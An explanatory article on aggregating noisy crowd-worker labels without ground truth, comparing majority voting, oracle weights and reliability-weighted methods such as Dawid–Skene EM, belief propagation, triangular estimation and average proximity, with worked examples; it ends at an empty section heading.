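# Combining noisy crowd-worker answers without ground truth: how reliability-weighted estimators are tested against majority voting and oracle weights

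## The problem and the three estimators being compared

In crowdsourcing, an organiser sends many small questions to a large group of people, usually over the internet, and collects their answers. A shop might ask whether two listings describe the same product, or a team of astronomers might ask what shape a galaxy has. Single answers are often wrong, so organisers usually put each question to several people and merge the replies, a step called label aggregation, truth inference or truth discovery. Merging is difficult because some people are careful, others guess, and the organiser has no correct answers to check them against.

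### Workers, items and a mostly empty table

Suppose there are n workers and m items. An item is a question that several workers answer, and a worker can be a paid crowd worker, a volunteer, or a language model. The answers form a table with a row for each item and a column for each worker. Most cells are empty because it would cost too much to have every worker answer every item (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*). For example, one set of product comparisons in the survey *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) has 24,945 answers from 176 workers on 8,315 items, which is three answers per item and fills less than 2% of the table.

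Redundancy is the number of answers collected per item. Every method of merging answers depends on it, because with one answer per item there is nothing to merge. *REALM* (2026), a work on training language models with unreliable labels, gives this limit as a reason to look beyond aggregation. Redundancy also raises the organiser's costs, since collecting a second answer to every item doubles the bill. The number of answers per worker matters too, because it is hard to judge a worker's reliability from only four answers. Zheng and colleagues found that on real platforms most workers answer a few items and a handful answer a great many.

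Each item has a correct answer, the ground truth, which stays hidden while the merging goes on. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the situation with three workers and six items, each asking whether two listings refer to the same product:

| Same product? | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Ground truth (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPad Two / iPad 2nd generation | no | (no answer) | yes | yes |
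| iPad Two / Apple iPhone 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| iPad Two / iPhone 4th generation | yes | no | no | no |
| iPad 2nd generation / Apple iPhone 4 | no | yes | no | no |
| iPad 2nd generation / iPhone 4th generation | no | yes | no | no |
| Apple iPhone 4 / iPhone 4th generation | no | no | yes | yes |

These are yes/no items. Multiple-choice items offer more options, as when a worker marks a tweet as positive, neutral or negative. Other items ask for a number, such as the height of Mount Everest, or a ranking, such as four cities by population. A yes/no item has only one wrong answer, so two workers who both get it wrong always agree. On a multiple-choice item, they can choose different wrong options. Numerical answers can be wrong by different amounts. Everest is 8,848 metres high, so 8,845 is a much better answer than 8,800. A worker may also consistently overestimate. Four cities can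 be ranked in 24 different orders, and a ranking that only swaps two adjacent cities in the correct order is nearly right.

A worker's reliability is how close their answers tend to be to the ground truth. For a yes/no item, it may be the probability that the worker answers correctly.

### Three ways to combine the answers

Majority voting counts every worker equally and takes the most frequent answer. For numbers, the equivalent is the plain mean or median. For rankings, it is any voting rule that treats the voters alike, such as giving each city points for its place in every worker's list and ordering the cities by their totals. A coin toss usually breaks ties, but *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) reports that in medical imaging a senior expert often decides. In the product table, majority voting gets the four middle items right and the last one wrong, and has to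 toss a coin for the first.

Majority voting is attractive because it doesn't require estimating how reliable each worker is, so bad estimates can't make it less accurate. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), a protocol in which eleven language models label texts, uses it partly because it is easy to interpret and needs no training data. But counting votes equally suits workers who are about equally good. Raykar and colleagues describe a case in which one true expert is outvoted by novices who all make the same mistake. Equal counting can also reduce accuracy when the novices err independently. If one worker is right 90% of the time on yes/no items and two others are right 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right about 79% of the time, which is worse than the good worker alone.

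Oracle weighting is the best weighting rule for someone who knows every worker's true reliability. For the three workers just described, it amounts to following the good one and ignoring the others. When the answers are numbers, it is typically a weighted mean that gives steadier workers more weight. For rankings, *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity* (Meir, Amir and colleagues, 2019) observes that voting rules usually have natural weighted versions. Nobody can use the oracle in practice, since the true reliabilities and the true answers are both unknown. It serves as a reference point for how much there is to gain from knowing workers' reliabilities.

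The name "oracle" can mislead, because this estimator is given the workers' reliabilities but not the true answers. Meir and colleagues give an invented example with five workers. On one item the true value is 8, the plain mean of the answers is 8.15 and the oracle-weighted mean is 8.31, so the plain mean is closer. On another the true value is −1 and the two means are −0.27 and −0.40, so the oracle is closer. The oracle's advantage is an average over many items and may not hold on any one of them. The information it needs also depends on how the workers are modelled. *Crowdsourced Labeling for Worker-Task Specialization Model* (2020) assumes that workers are better at some types of item than at others, so oracle weighting needs each worker's type and each item's type as well as the reliabilities.

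The reliability-weighted estimator is the practical proposal compared with these two reference points. It infers each worker's reliability from the answers alone and gives the better workers more weight. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) explains that, for multiple-choice items, most aggregation methods amount to a weighted majority vote, and majority voting is the special case in which every weight is one. The three estimators can therefore use the same voting rule and differ chiefly in where their weights come from. The reliability-weighted estimator does not necessarily perform between the other two, because if it infers the reliabilities badly, it may give too much weight to the wrong workers and do worse than majority voting.

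### Judging the workers by their answers

Identifying the good workers requires the correct answers, but finding the correct answers is easier when we know which workers are good. Raykar and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg problem" and encountered it while training software to read medical scans. Only a biopsy can show whether a suspicious spot is cancer, and a biopsy is expensive, invasive and potentially dangerous. The developers instead have the opinions of several radiologists, from novices to leading experts, who often disagree.

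If workers' reliability can be estimated without ground truth, the estimate has to come from how much they agree. In the product table, excluding the tied first item, worker 3 agrees with the majority on four of the other five items, while workers 1 and 2 each agree on three. This one-item difference is weak evidence, but it points to the right person, since worker 3 is correct on all six items. Meir and colleagues name this idea after the opening of *Anna Karenina*. Good workers resemble one another because they all stay near the truth, while each bad worker is bad in a different way. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026), which combines the answers of several language models, compares the task to that of a jury working out which witnesses to believe from the testimony itself.

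Agreement with the majority can mislead about reliability when workers don't answer independently. Suppose worker 2 had copied worker 1 on the last five items. Those two would form the majority every time and agree with it on all five. Worker 3, still correct throughout, would agree with it on only two and look like the least reliable of the three.

Conditional independence rules out such a case. It means that once the true answer is fixed, one worker's mistake gives no information about another's. The workers' answers are still correlated, but only through the truth: if worker 1 says yes, the truth is more likely to be yes, so worker 2 is more likely to say yes as well. Much of the field makes this assumption, including *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to both people and language models. The assumption is often false.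 Raykar and colleagues adopt it but concede this in a footnote, giving the example of an advanced cancer that is so easy to see that almost all radiologists give it the same label.

### Where the problem comes from

The mathematics of majority voting goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published in 1785. The theorem concerns a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, the theorem assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. Under these assumptions, among groups of odd size, the majority in a larger group is right more often than in a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of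 the time, a majority vote among three is right about 65% of the time, and among five about 68%.

Both assumptions matter for crowds of workers. Condorcet's voters are equally competent, so there is no reason to trust some more than others. Independence is hard to secure because voters who never speak to one another can still err together if they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same overheated room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma. If we hold only the correct verdict fixed, jurors who heard the same lying witness will still go wrong together. Holding the evidence fixed as well may make their remaining errors independent, but in some cases, including that of the lying witness, a typical juror is then more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the theorem's other assumption.

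The idea of rating voters without an answer key, instead of just counting them, came from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated the error rates of observers, who may record the same fact about a patient differently, without knowing the patient's true response. According to the documentation of Stan, a statistical programming language, the task was to code what doctors say about patient histories. Machine-learning researchers faced the same problem in the 1990s, when they had people mark volcanoes in satellite images of Venus.

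The internet then made it cheap to collect answers from many people. The journalist Jeff Howe introduced the word "crowdsourcing" in *Wired* in 2006, and marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk let anyone buy thousands of small judgements from strangers. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the underlying idea back to Francis Galton's 1907 report on a crowd that collectively guessed the weight of an ox, an example of taking a plain average of numerical answers. They also note that ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, contains approximately 14 million annotations from some 25,000 Mechanical Turk workers. Developers of large language models have since made heavy use of crowds, for example to judge which of a model's replies is better, and then trained the models on those judgements.

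Language models now label data in place of people and act as judges that grade the output of other models. The problem has the same form, since several judges of unknown reliability answer the same items. However, the independence assumption may be harder to defend for models trained on much the same text. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) treats conditional independence, which the classical models assume, as a special case.

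### Why not simply test the workers?

An organiser could break the circle by finding out the answers to a few items and scoring each worker on them. These items are called gold questions or control questions. Workers can answer them in a qualification test before they start, or the organiser can mix them, unmarked, with the real items in a hidden test. The resulting reliability scores can weight votes in the same way as scores estimated from the workers' answers alone.

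Gold questions are widely used and helpful, but each version has drawbacks. Zheng and colleagues note that qualification tests are typically unpaid and that many workers will not take them, while hidden tests spend money on questions whose answers the organiser already has. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, describe the second problem as a trade-off, because with a fixed budget, more control questions give a better picture of the workers but leave fewer answers to the items of real interest. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of answers a worker gives. That is ten for a worker who gives a hundred answers and three for one who gives nine, so gold questions are a larger share of the work for occasional workers,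 who make up most of a typical crowd.

Short tests are also imprecise. If a worker who is right 80% of the time answers twenty gold questions, the score has a standard error of about nine percentage points, enough to confuse a good worker with a middling one. If the pool of gold questions is small, the questions recur and workers learn to recognise them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) mentions collusion among workers as a further weakness. For judgements about language-model replies, it proposes picking gold questions with highly certain answers. Such questions make the test fair, but a worker may do well on them and badly on the doubtful questions for which the organiser needed a crowd.

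Finally, someone has to know the true answers. For many items, an expert can supply them at a cost. Identifying a shadow on a scan may take surgery, and Raykar and colleagues add that even a biopsy is sometimes inconclusive. Questions about the mood of a text or the merit of a picture may have no objective answer.

How much of the oracle's advantage over majority voting can an estimator obtain without knowing any of the correct answers? Answering this requires a known truth to score the estimator against. A mathematician can assume a truth and derive what follows. A simulation can generate workers whose reliability the programmer has set. A researcher can also take human answers to items that experts have already labeled, hide those labels from the estimator, and then use them to score its results. Simulated workers may make more regular errors than real ones, and experts make mistakes too.

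## How reliability is inferred from the answers alone

Most estimators start from a rough guess at the true answers, use it to rate the workers, use the ratings to improve the answers, and repeat the last two steps until nothing changes. Others first rate the workers by how often they agree with one another, then combine their answers. The product table from the previous section, with three workers and six pairs of products, is small enough to try both approaches by hand. The results differ a great deal, mostly because seventeen answers are too few for some of the methods.

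### Iterative weighted voting

The simplest approach begins with an ordinary majority vote. The organiser treats the winning answers as if they were true, counts how often each worker departed from them, gives more weight to the workers with fewer departures, and votes again. Zheng and colleagues work through the product table with a version named PM, which sets the weights like this:

weight = −ln(the worker's mistakes ÷ the most mistakes any worker made)

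The worker with the most mistakes therefore gets a weight of 0. A "mistake" here is an answer that differs from the current vote, which may be wrong.

The first vote is the majority vote from the previous section, which gets the last pair (the two iPhone 4 listings) wrong. Zheng and colleagues let the tie on the first pair fall to yes, which happens to be right. The rounds then go as follows:

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
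|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes against the first vote | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight in the second vote | 0 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Mistakes against the second vote | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Weight at the end | 0 | 0.29 | 16.09 |

The second vote corrects the last pair. Workers 1 and 2 still answer no, but their combined weight is now 0.41, against 1.10 for worker 3. All six answers are then right and stay that way. Worker 3 has no mistakes left, so the formula would give an infinite weight. The reported 16.09 probably comes from software replacing the zero with a tiny number.

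This success depends on the coin toss. If the toss had given the first pair a no, all three workers would have had two mistakes against the first vote. Every weight would then be −ln(2/2) = 0, and the weighted vote could not favor either answer. Reliability-weighted estimators often depend on the first guess in this way. They improve one that is roughly right, but a slightly different one can lead to a different result.

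*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) uses a gentler weight. If a worker agrees with the current vote on a share w of their answers, and each item has L options, the weight is L × w − 1. For yes/no items that is 2w − 1, which is 1 for a worker who always agrees, 0 for one who agrees half the time, and −1 for one who never agrees. A negative weight reverses the worker's answers. After the lucky coin toss, this rule also labels all six pairs correctly. After the unlucky one, the weights are 0.33, 0.20 and 0.33, so the last pair stays wrong, the first stays tied, and another round changes nothing. Li and Yu acknowledge that their method can get stuck in this way.

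They also tried the weight ln((L − 1)w ÷ (1 − w)), which is best when w is the worker's true accuracy (the next section explains why). They consider it risky when w is only an estimate, because it grows without limit as w approaches 1. On yes/no items, a worker with an estimated accuracy of 99% counts about five times as much as one at 60% under the gentler rule, and about eleven times as much under the logarithm. The logarithm therefore does far more damage if the 99% estimate is high only by luck.

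Streaks of that kind are common because most workers answer few items. Under PM, a worker who answers one item and agrees with the majority counts as having made no mistakes and gets the highest weight. Zheng and colleagues describe a related method, CATD, that addresses this by multiplying each worker's weight by a factor that increases with the number of items the worker has answered.

Iterative voting adapts easily to different kinds of item. For numbers, the organiser takes a weighted mean and scores each worker by how far their answers are from it. For rankings, the organiser can use any voting rule that accepts weights, and scores each worker by how many pairs they order differently from the result. The method always relies on the first vote being mostly right. If it is mostly wrong, the workers who agreed with it gain weight, and further rounds reinforce the error.

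### The Dawid–Skene model

A vote turns each item into a definite yes or no, so an item that split two to one affects the workers' ratings as much as a unanimous one. Dawid and Skene's method keeps the doubt, by working with the probability of each possible answer. It also describes workers in more detail. Each worker has a confusion matrix, a table with a row for every possible true answer and a column for every answer the worker might give. Zheng and colleagues give this example for yes/no items:

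| | Worker answers yes | Worker answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Truth is no | 0.3 | 0.7 |

This worker leans towards yes, and a single accuracy figure would hide that.

Suppose we knew every worker's matrix. We could then calculate how probable the collected answers are, a quantity that statisticians call the likelihood:

likelihood = ∏ over items [ ∑ over possible truths t of P(t) × ∏ over the item's workers of C(t, a) ]

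Here a is the answer a worker gave, C(t, a) is the probability in that worker's matrix of giving a when the truth is t, and P(t) is the share of items whose true answer is t. The sum covers every possible true answer because the truth is unknown. The product inside the sum multiplies the workers' probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent given the true answer.

The method looks for the matrices that make this likelihood as large as possible. No formula gives them directly, so it uses expectation-maximisation, usually shortened to EM, which alternates two steps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, set them out in full:

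1. E-step. For each item, compute the probability of each possible truth, given the current matrices. It is proportional to P(t) × ∏ C(t, a) over the workers who answered the item.
2. M-step. Recompute each worker's matrix by counting. C(t, a) is the number of items on which the worker answered a, with each item counted only to the extent that its truth is probably t, divided by the same count over everything the worker answered.

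Each round increases the likelihood or leaves it where it was.

The product table illustrates the fractional counting. For simplicity, this example assumes that each worker has one accuracy for both kinds of item (the one-coin model). The starting accuracies are 50%, 60% and 83%, the workers' rates of agreement with the first vote. For the last pair, worker 1's no has no effect, because a worker who is 50% accurate gives no information. Worker 2's no multiplies the odds of yes by 0.4/0.6, and worker 3's yes multiplies them by 0.83/0.17, or about 5. The resulting odds are 3.3 to 1, a 77% probability that the two listings match. The first pair has an 83% probability of yes, and the remaining four have probabilities of no between 77% and 88%.

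In the M-step, worker 3 is therefore credited with 0.77 of a correct answer for the last pair, while workers 1 and 2 are credited with 0.23 each. The new accuracy estimates are 36%, 49% and 82%, against true values of 33%, 40% and 100%. In the next round, worker 1's answers begin to count as evidence for the opposite answer, and the probability that the last pair matches rises to 89%.

That calculation assumed that yes and no were equally common. In the full dataset the example comes from, only about 12% of the pairs match. Starting from 12%, the same evidence would give the last pair a 31% chance of matching, and the method would answer no. The method therefore includes an estimate of P(t), which matters most when one answer is rare.

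The likelihood usually has several peaks, and EM climbs to the one nearest its starting point. One false peak always exists, because replacing every accuracy by its opposite (so that 80% becomes 20%) and flipping every true answer leaves the collected answers exactly as probable as before, assuming yes and no start out equally likely. Collecting more data therefore cannot rule out the false peak. Organisers usually start EM from majority voting, which puts it near the peak where workers are mostly right. *Lloyd's algorithm* is a standard way of sorting data into clusters, and *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) adapts it to crowds by giving each item a definite answer where EM would give probabilities. It also starts from majority voting, which is the natural choice and takes less computation than the matrix methods described below.

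Estimating a full matrix for each worker takes many answers, because the matrix has two free numbers when there are two options, twelve when there are four, and ninety when there are ten. Li and Yu point out that the full model often overfits small datasets, meaning it fits chance patterns in the data. They list two simpler versions. One has a separate accuracy for each true answer but treats all the wrong options as equally likely. The other, the one-coin model, has a single number per worker. Raykar and colleagues' method keeps the full matrix but adds a prior belief about each worker's matrix, which works much like adding a few imaginary answers to the counts.

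The Dawid–Skene model is designed for yes/no and multiple-choice items. Variants for numeric answers replace the confusion matrix with the variance of each worker's errors. Rankings are harder to handle. An organiser can split a ranking into yes/no questions ("is a above b?") and infer each answer separately, but the inferred answers may contradict one another, for example by putting a above b, b above c and c above a.

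### Belief propagation

In both methods so far, the organiser judges each worker against a result that the worker's own answer helped decide. With three answers per item, that answer is a third of the vote. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) avoids this by leaving out each worker's own answer when rating them. Its algorithm is inspired by belief propagation, a general technique for computing probabilities by passing numbers along the links of a network.

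In this network, a link joins each worker to each item they answered. Yes counts as +1 and no as −1. Every link carries two numbers, which the algorithm updates in turn:

- item to worker: the sum, over the item's *other* workers, of (their answer × their current rating)
- worker to item: the sum, over the worker's *other* items, of (the worker's answer × the item's current number)

Each item has a running estimate of its true answer, positive for yes and negative for no. Each worker has a rating, which rises whenever the worker's answer agrees with the estimate from the other workers' answers. The ratings start as random numbers averaging 1. After some rounds, each item's final answer is the sign of the sum of its workers' answers, each multiplied by that worker's rating. Each round takes about as much computing as a majority vote.

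On the product table, when every rating starts at 1, the second vote is yes for all six pairs, which is wrong for four of them. This happens because each worker disagrees with the others more often than they agree, so all three ratings turn negative and the algorithm reverses everyone's answers, including those of worker 3, who was right throughout.

Karger and colleagues designed the algorithm for large crowds in which the organiser hands out the items at random, so six items are an unfair test. But they also found a limit that applies to large crowds. Let ℓ be the number of answers per item and r the number of items per worker. Let q be the average of (2p − 1)², where p is a worker's accuracy, so that q is 1 for a crowd that is always right and 0 for one that only guesses. Repetition helps only if

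(ℓ − 1) × (r − 1) × q² > 1

If each item gets three answers, and one worker in five is always right while the rest guess (q = 0.2), each worker has to answer at least 14 items. If only one worker in ten is always right, the minimum is 52. Below the limit, Karger and colleagues' simulations showed the error increasing with every round, so it is best to stop after the first, which is essentially majority voting. They report similar behaviour in other methods, including EM.

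The algorithm also assumes that workers are right more than half the time on average. A crowd that was always wrong would have a perfect q of 1, but its answers alone would not show the mistake. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say if everybody answered. The assumption then holds automatically, but the algorithm is estimating majority opinion, which does not tell a radiologist whether a shadow is cancer.

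The method handles yes/no items, with one accuracy per worker. Its extension to multiple-choice items turns each one into a series of yes/no questions.

### Reading reliability off agreement

The other methods in this family use agreement between workers instead of passing numbers back and forth. Under conditional independence, the rate at which two workers agree depends only on how accurate each one is. If a worker is right with probability p, their edge over guessing is e = 2p − 1, which is 0.8 for someone who is right 90% of the time, 0 for a guesser and −1 for someone who is always wrong. On yes/no items, the share of items on which two workers agree minus the share on which they disagree equals, on average, the product of their edges.

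One pair of workers gives one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough. With three workers there are three equations and three unknowns. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, call their version triangular estimation. If the balances are B₁₂, B₁₃ and B₂₃, then

e₁² = B₁₂ × B₁₃ ÷ B₂₃

because e₂ and e₃ cancel out. Take the three workers from the previous section who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The good worker agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, and the two weaker ones agree with each other on 52%. The balances are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and 0.16 × 0.16 ÷ 0.04 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8. Three unremarkable agreement rates reveal that one of the workers is right nine times out of ten.

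The square root gives the size of a worker's edge over guessing but not its sign. Bonald and Combes determine the sign by assuming that the workers' edges add up to more than zero. They also need at least three workers who are not guessing. In larger crowds, they estimate each worker's edge using the two other workers whose answers are most strongly correlated with each other.

The division is a problem because the balance can come out negative by chance. If the two weaker workers have 100 items in common, their observed agreement rate has a standard error of five percentage points, so a true 52% can easily show up as 49%. The formula then requires the square root of a negative number. Bonald and Combes's algorithm ignores the minus sign. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 2,500 shared items.

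With only six items, the estimates can be badly wrong. In the product table, workers 1 and 2 agree on one of their five shared items, workers 1 and 3 on two of six, and workers 2 and 3 on two of five. From these rates, triangular estimation gives an edge of 1 to worker 1, who is the worst of the three, and 0.33 to worker 3. It then adopts worker 1's answers and gets four of the six items wrong. The error comes entirely from the agreement rate between workers 1 and 2, which happens to be 20% when their true accuracies imply about 53%.

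Spectral methods use all the agreements at once. If we write the answers as +1 and −1 in a table of items by workers, the average value in each cell is the item's true answer multiplied by the worker's edge. The table is then a single pattern plus noise, and standard matrix software can extract the strongest pattern (the leading singular vector). Karger and colleagues' algorithm does essentially the same thing, which is why, unlike EM, it reaches the same result from almost any random start. Other spectral methods use a table of how often each pair of workers agree, or of how many workers gave the same answer to each pair of items. When a table has too few answers, the noise is as strong as the pattern.

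*Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions* (2013) objects that the earlier spectral methods depend on there being only two possible true answers. Zhang and colleagues go beyond two options, and use the result as a better starting point for EM:

1. Divide the workers into three groups and, for each item, average the answers within each group.
2. Measure how often each combination of answers from the three groups occurs, and split this pattern into as many parts as there are options. Each part gives the groups' typical answers when one particular option is true.
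3. Decide which part belongs to which option. The split doesn't reveal this, so they match each part to the option that the group chose most often.
4. Work out each worker's own confusion matrix from how their answers go together with those of another group, and pass the matrices to EM.

Step 3 assumes that the workers in each group, on average, give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. This can hold even if some of them are usually wrong.

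All these methods rely on workers answering the same items, and most workers share few items with others. Bonald and Combes removed everyone with fewer than ten answers before testing on real data. Without that step, neither their algorithm nor the others they tried consistently matched majority voting. The methods also overrate workers who agree without knowing the answers. If three workers answer no to everything without looking, they agree on 100% of items, and triangular estimation rates all three as perfect.

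### Average proximity

Meir and colleagues' method, based on the *Anna Karenina* idea from the previous section, rates each worker by their average distance from all the other workers and gives closer workers more weight. For yes/no items, the distance between two workers is the share of items on which they disagree. The method uses neither the matrix algebra nor the division between pairs.

Why should this work? Suppose worker i is wrong on a share f of items, worker j is wrong on a share g, and their errors are independent. On a yes/no item they disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right:

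P(disagree) = f(1 − g) + g(1 − f) = f + g − 2fg

Now average over all the other workers j. The only thing that varies is g, and its average is the crowd's mean error rate, μ. So worker i's expected distance from the others is

f + μ − 2fμ = μ + (1 − 2μ)f

This is a straight line in f. Worse workers are further from the rest, and the slope, 1 − 2μ, shows how much further. It depends on the crowd:

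| Crowd's mean error rate | Distance of a worker who errs on 10% of items | Distance of a worker who errs on 40% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The two workers are easy to tell apart in a good crowd. When the crowd errs 40% of the time, their average distances from the other workers differ by 0.06, a gap that noise can hide unless they have answered hundreds of items. At 50% the distances are equal, and above 50% the better worker is farther from the others and gets the lower weight. Average proximity, belief propagation and EM all face this ambiguity.

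With more than two options, two wrong workers may still disagree. If they choose the same wrong answer with probability c, the slope becomes 1 − (1 + c)μ. With four options and all wrong answers equally popular, c is 1/3 and the ordering holds until the crowd is wrong 75% of the time. An earlier version assumed that wrong answers are equally popular, and an anonymous reviewer objected that they almost never are. For example, far more people will wrongly name Philadelphia than Scranton as the capital of Pennsylvania. Meir and colleagues replaced the assumption with the quantity c, but a popular wrong answer still pushes c towards 1 and the slope back towards the yes/no case.

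In the product table, the average distances are 0.73 for worker 1, 0.70 for worker 2 and 0.63 for worker 3. They rank the workers correctly, though the gaps are small. If we make each weight proportional to similarity (1 minus the distance), worker 3 settles the tied first pair correctly, but workers 1 and 2 still outvote worker 3 on the last pair, so five of the six pairs are correct.

The method works for any kind of answer for which distance can be measured. For numbers, Meir and colleagues use the squared difference. The slope is then 1 however inaccurate the crowd is, provided that the workers' errors average out to zero, and scoring workers by their distance from the plain mean gives the same weights. A shared bias distorts the ranking of workers. Suppose most people overestimate a building's height by 10 metres on average, with a variance of 25. Someone who always gives the exact height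 has an average squared distance of 125 from the others, while someone who always overestimates by exactly 10 metres has a distance of 25 and so looks much more reliable. For free text or drawings, which cannot be averaged, the organiser can use the answer of the worker with the smallest distance.

A ranking becomes a list of yes/no answers, one for each pair of alternatives, and the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. Meir, Amir and colleagues, in *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery for Rank Aggregation*, give an example with five alternatives whose true order is a, b, c, d, e. Five simulated workers rank them:

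| Worker | Ranking | Pairs reversed from the truth | Mean number of pairs ordered differently from the other workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b a c d e | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | a b c e d | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | a b d c e | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | a d b c e | 2 | 2.75 |
| 5 | b a e d c | 4 | 3.25 |

The worst worker's ranking is the furthest from the others, and the second worst worker's is the second furthest. Among the three equally good workers, however, worker 3 appears most reliable because worker 4's ranking differs from worker 3's on only one pair. Both mistakenly place d above c, which makes each of them look better.

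The published mean distances are 5/12, 5/12, 4/12, 11/24 and 13/24, which are the numbers above divided by 6. The divisor should be 10, because five alternatives form 10 pairs and only four alternatives form 6. The mistake doesn't change the order of the workers, but it does change their weights. Under the algorithm's formula, worker 3 should count 1.8 times as much as worker 5, but dividing by 6 makes it 2.8 times.

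Each alternative scores 4 points for each first place, 3 for each second place and so on. Without weights, d beats c by 7 points to 6, although c should rank higher. With the proximity weights (dividing by 10), d still wins, by 13.9 to 12.3. Weights calculated from the workers' true distances put c ahead by 12.4 to 11.2 and recover the correct order. The proximity weights order the workers roughly correctly, but they are too similar to correct the result, and the largest goes to a worker who wrongly ranked d above c.

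Shared mistakes can also make the method fail completely. Suppose the correct order is a, b, c and nearly everyone answers a, c, b. One worker answers b, a, c, which reverses one pair, and another answers c, b, a, which reverses all three. Both differ from the common answer on two pairs, so the method gives them the same rating. Without the independence assumption, the guarantee for yes/no items and rankings is much weaker. With enough data, the method can separate workers whose error is below the crowd's mean from those whose error is more than three times the mean, but it may fail to separate workers whose errors are closer than that.

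Copying is an even worse problem. Suppose three honest workers each err independently on 20% of yes/no items, while two others err on 40% and give identical answers. An honest worker disagrees with another honest worker on 32% of items and with a copier on 44%, for an average distance of 0.38. A copier disagrees with the honest workers on 44% of items and with the other copier on none, for an average distance of 0.33, so the copiers get higher ratings than the honest workers.

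Meir and colleagues have an iterative version of average proximity, which recalculates each worker's distance while giving more weight to the better-rated workers. This should help when errors are independent, because each worker is then compared mainly with more reliable ones. It fails badly in the copying example. A worker's weight is the largest distance minus their own, so after the first round the honest workers have a weight of 0 and the copiers have all the weight. Meir and colleagues recognise that a group submitting similar answers can raise its own weights, and note that spectral methods can sometimes detect such groups.

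## What theory proves about weights

If an organiser knew how reliable every worker was, the best weights for any kind of item would follow from probability theory in a few lines, as long as the workers' errors were independent given the true answer. Having to estimate the reliabilities reduces accuracy, and mathematicians have proved much less about that loss.

### Yes/no items

Take an item that is as likely to be a yes as a no, and a worker who is right with probability p either way. By Bayes' rule, a yes from this worker multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1 − p), and a no divides them by the same amount. A worker who is right 90% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 9, and one who is right 60% of the time by 1.5. Because the workers err independently, their factors multiply, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

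ln(odds of yes) = ∑ over the yes answers of ln(p/(1 − p)) − ∑ over the no answers of ln(p/(1 − p))

Yes is more likely to be the true answer whenever this number is positive. The oracle is therefore a weighted majority vote in which each worker's weight is ln(p/(1 − p)). No other rule can be right more often, because this one picks the more likely answer for every possible set of worker responses. Bonald and Combes credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and to Shapley and Grofman (1984), and prove that it remains optimal when each worker answers only some of the items. Meir and colleagues trace it to 1933, when Neyman and Pearson found the best way to test one statistical hypothesis against another.

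The oracle weight is 2.20 for a worker who is right 90% of the time, 0.85 at 70%, 0.41 at 60%, and 0 at 50%, which is random guessing. Below 50% the weight is negative, so that worker's yes counts as evidence for no. One 90% worker outweighs five 60% workers who all give the opposite answer, but not six.

How much does this gain? It depends on how unequal the workers are:

| Workers' accuracies | Majority voting | Oracle weighting | Following one of the weakest workers |
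|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 60%, 60% | 79.2% | 90% | 60% |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 70% |
| 90%, 90%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 87.7% | 92.7% | 60% |

In the top row, the majority is right if the good worker and at least one other are right (0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756) or if the good worker is wrong and both others are right (0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036). The oracle always follows the good worker, whose weight of 2.20 exceeds the other two workers' combined weight of 0.81. In the middle row, the workers are equally accurate and have equal weights, so the oracle is the same as majority voting. The five-worker crowd comes from *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021), where the majority is right less often than either 90% worker alone. The oracle follows the two strong workers when they agree and uses the other three workers' votes when they don't, which makes it more accurate than both the majority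 and a single 90% worker.

The last column shows how a bad weight estimate hurts accuracy. With three workers and positive weights, either one worker outweighs the other two combined and decides the answer, or the result is the same as majority voting. Small errors in the weights are therefore often harmless, but in the 90/60/60 crowd, an error that lets a 60% worker decide puts accuracy 19 percentage points below majority voting. An estimator that always ends up following a single worker in this crowd has to pick the 90% worker at least 64% of the time to match majority voting. If all three workers are equally accurate, such an estimator can only do worse than majority voting.

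### Multiple-choice items

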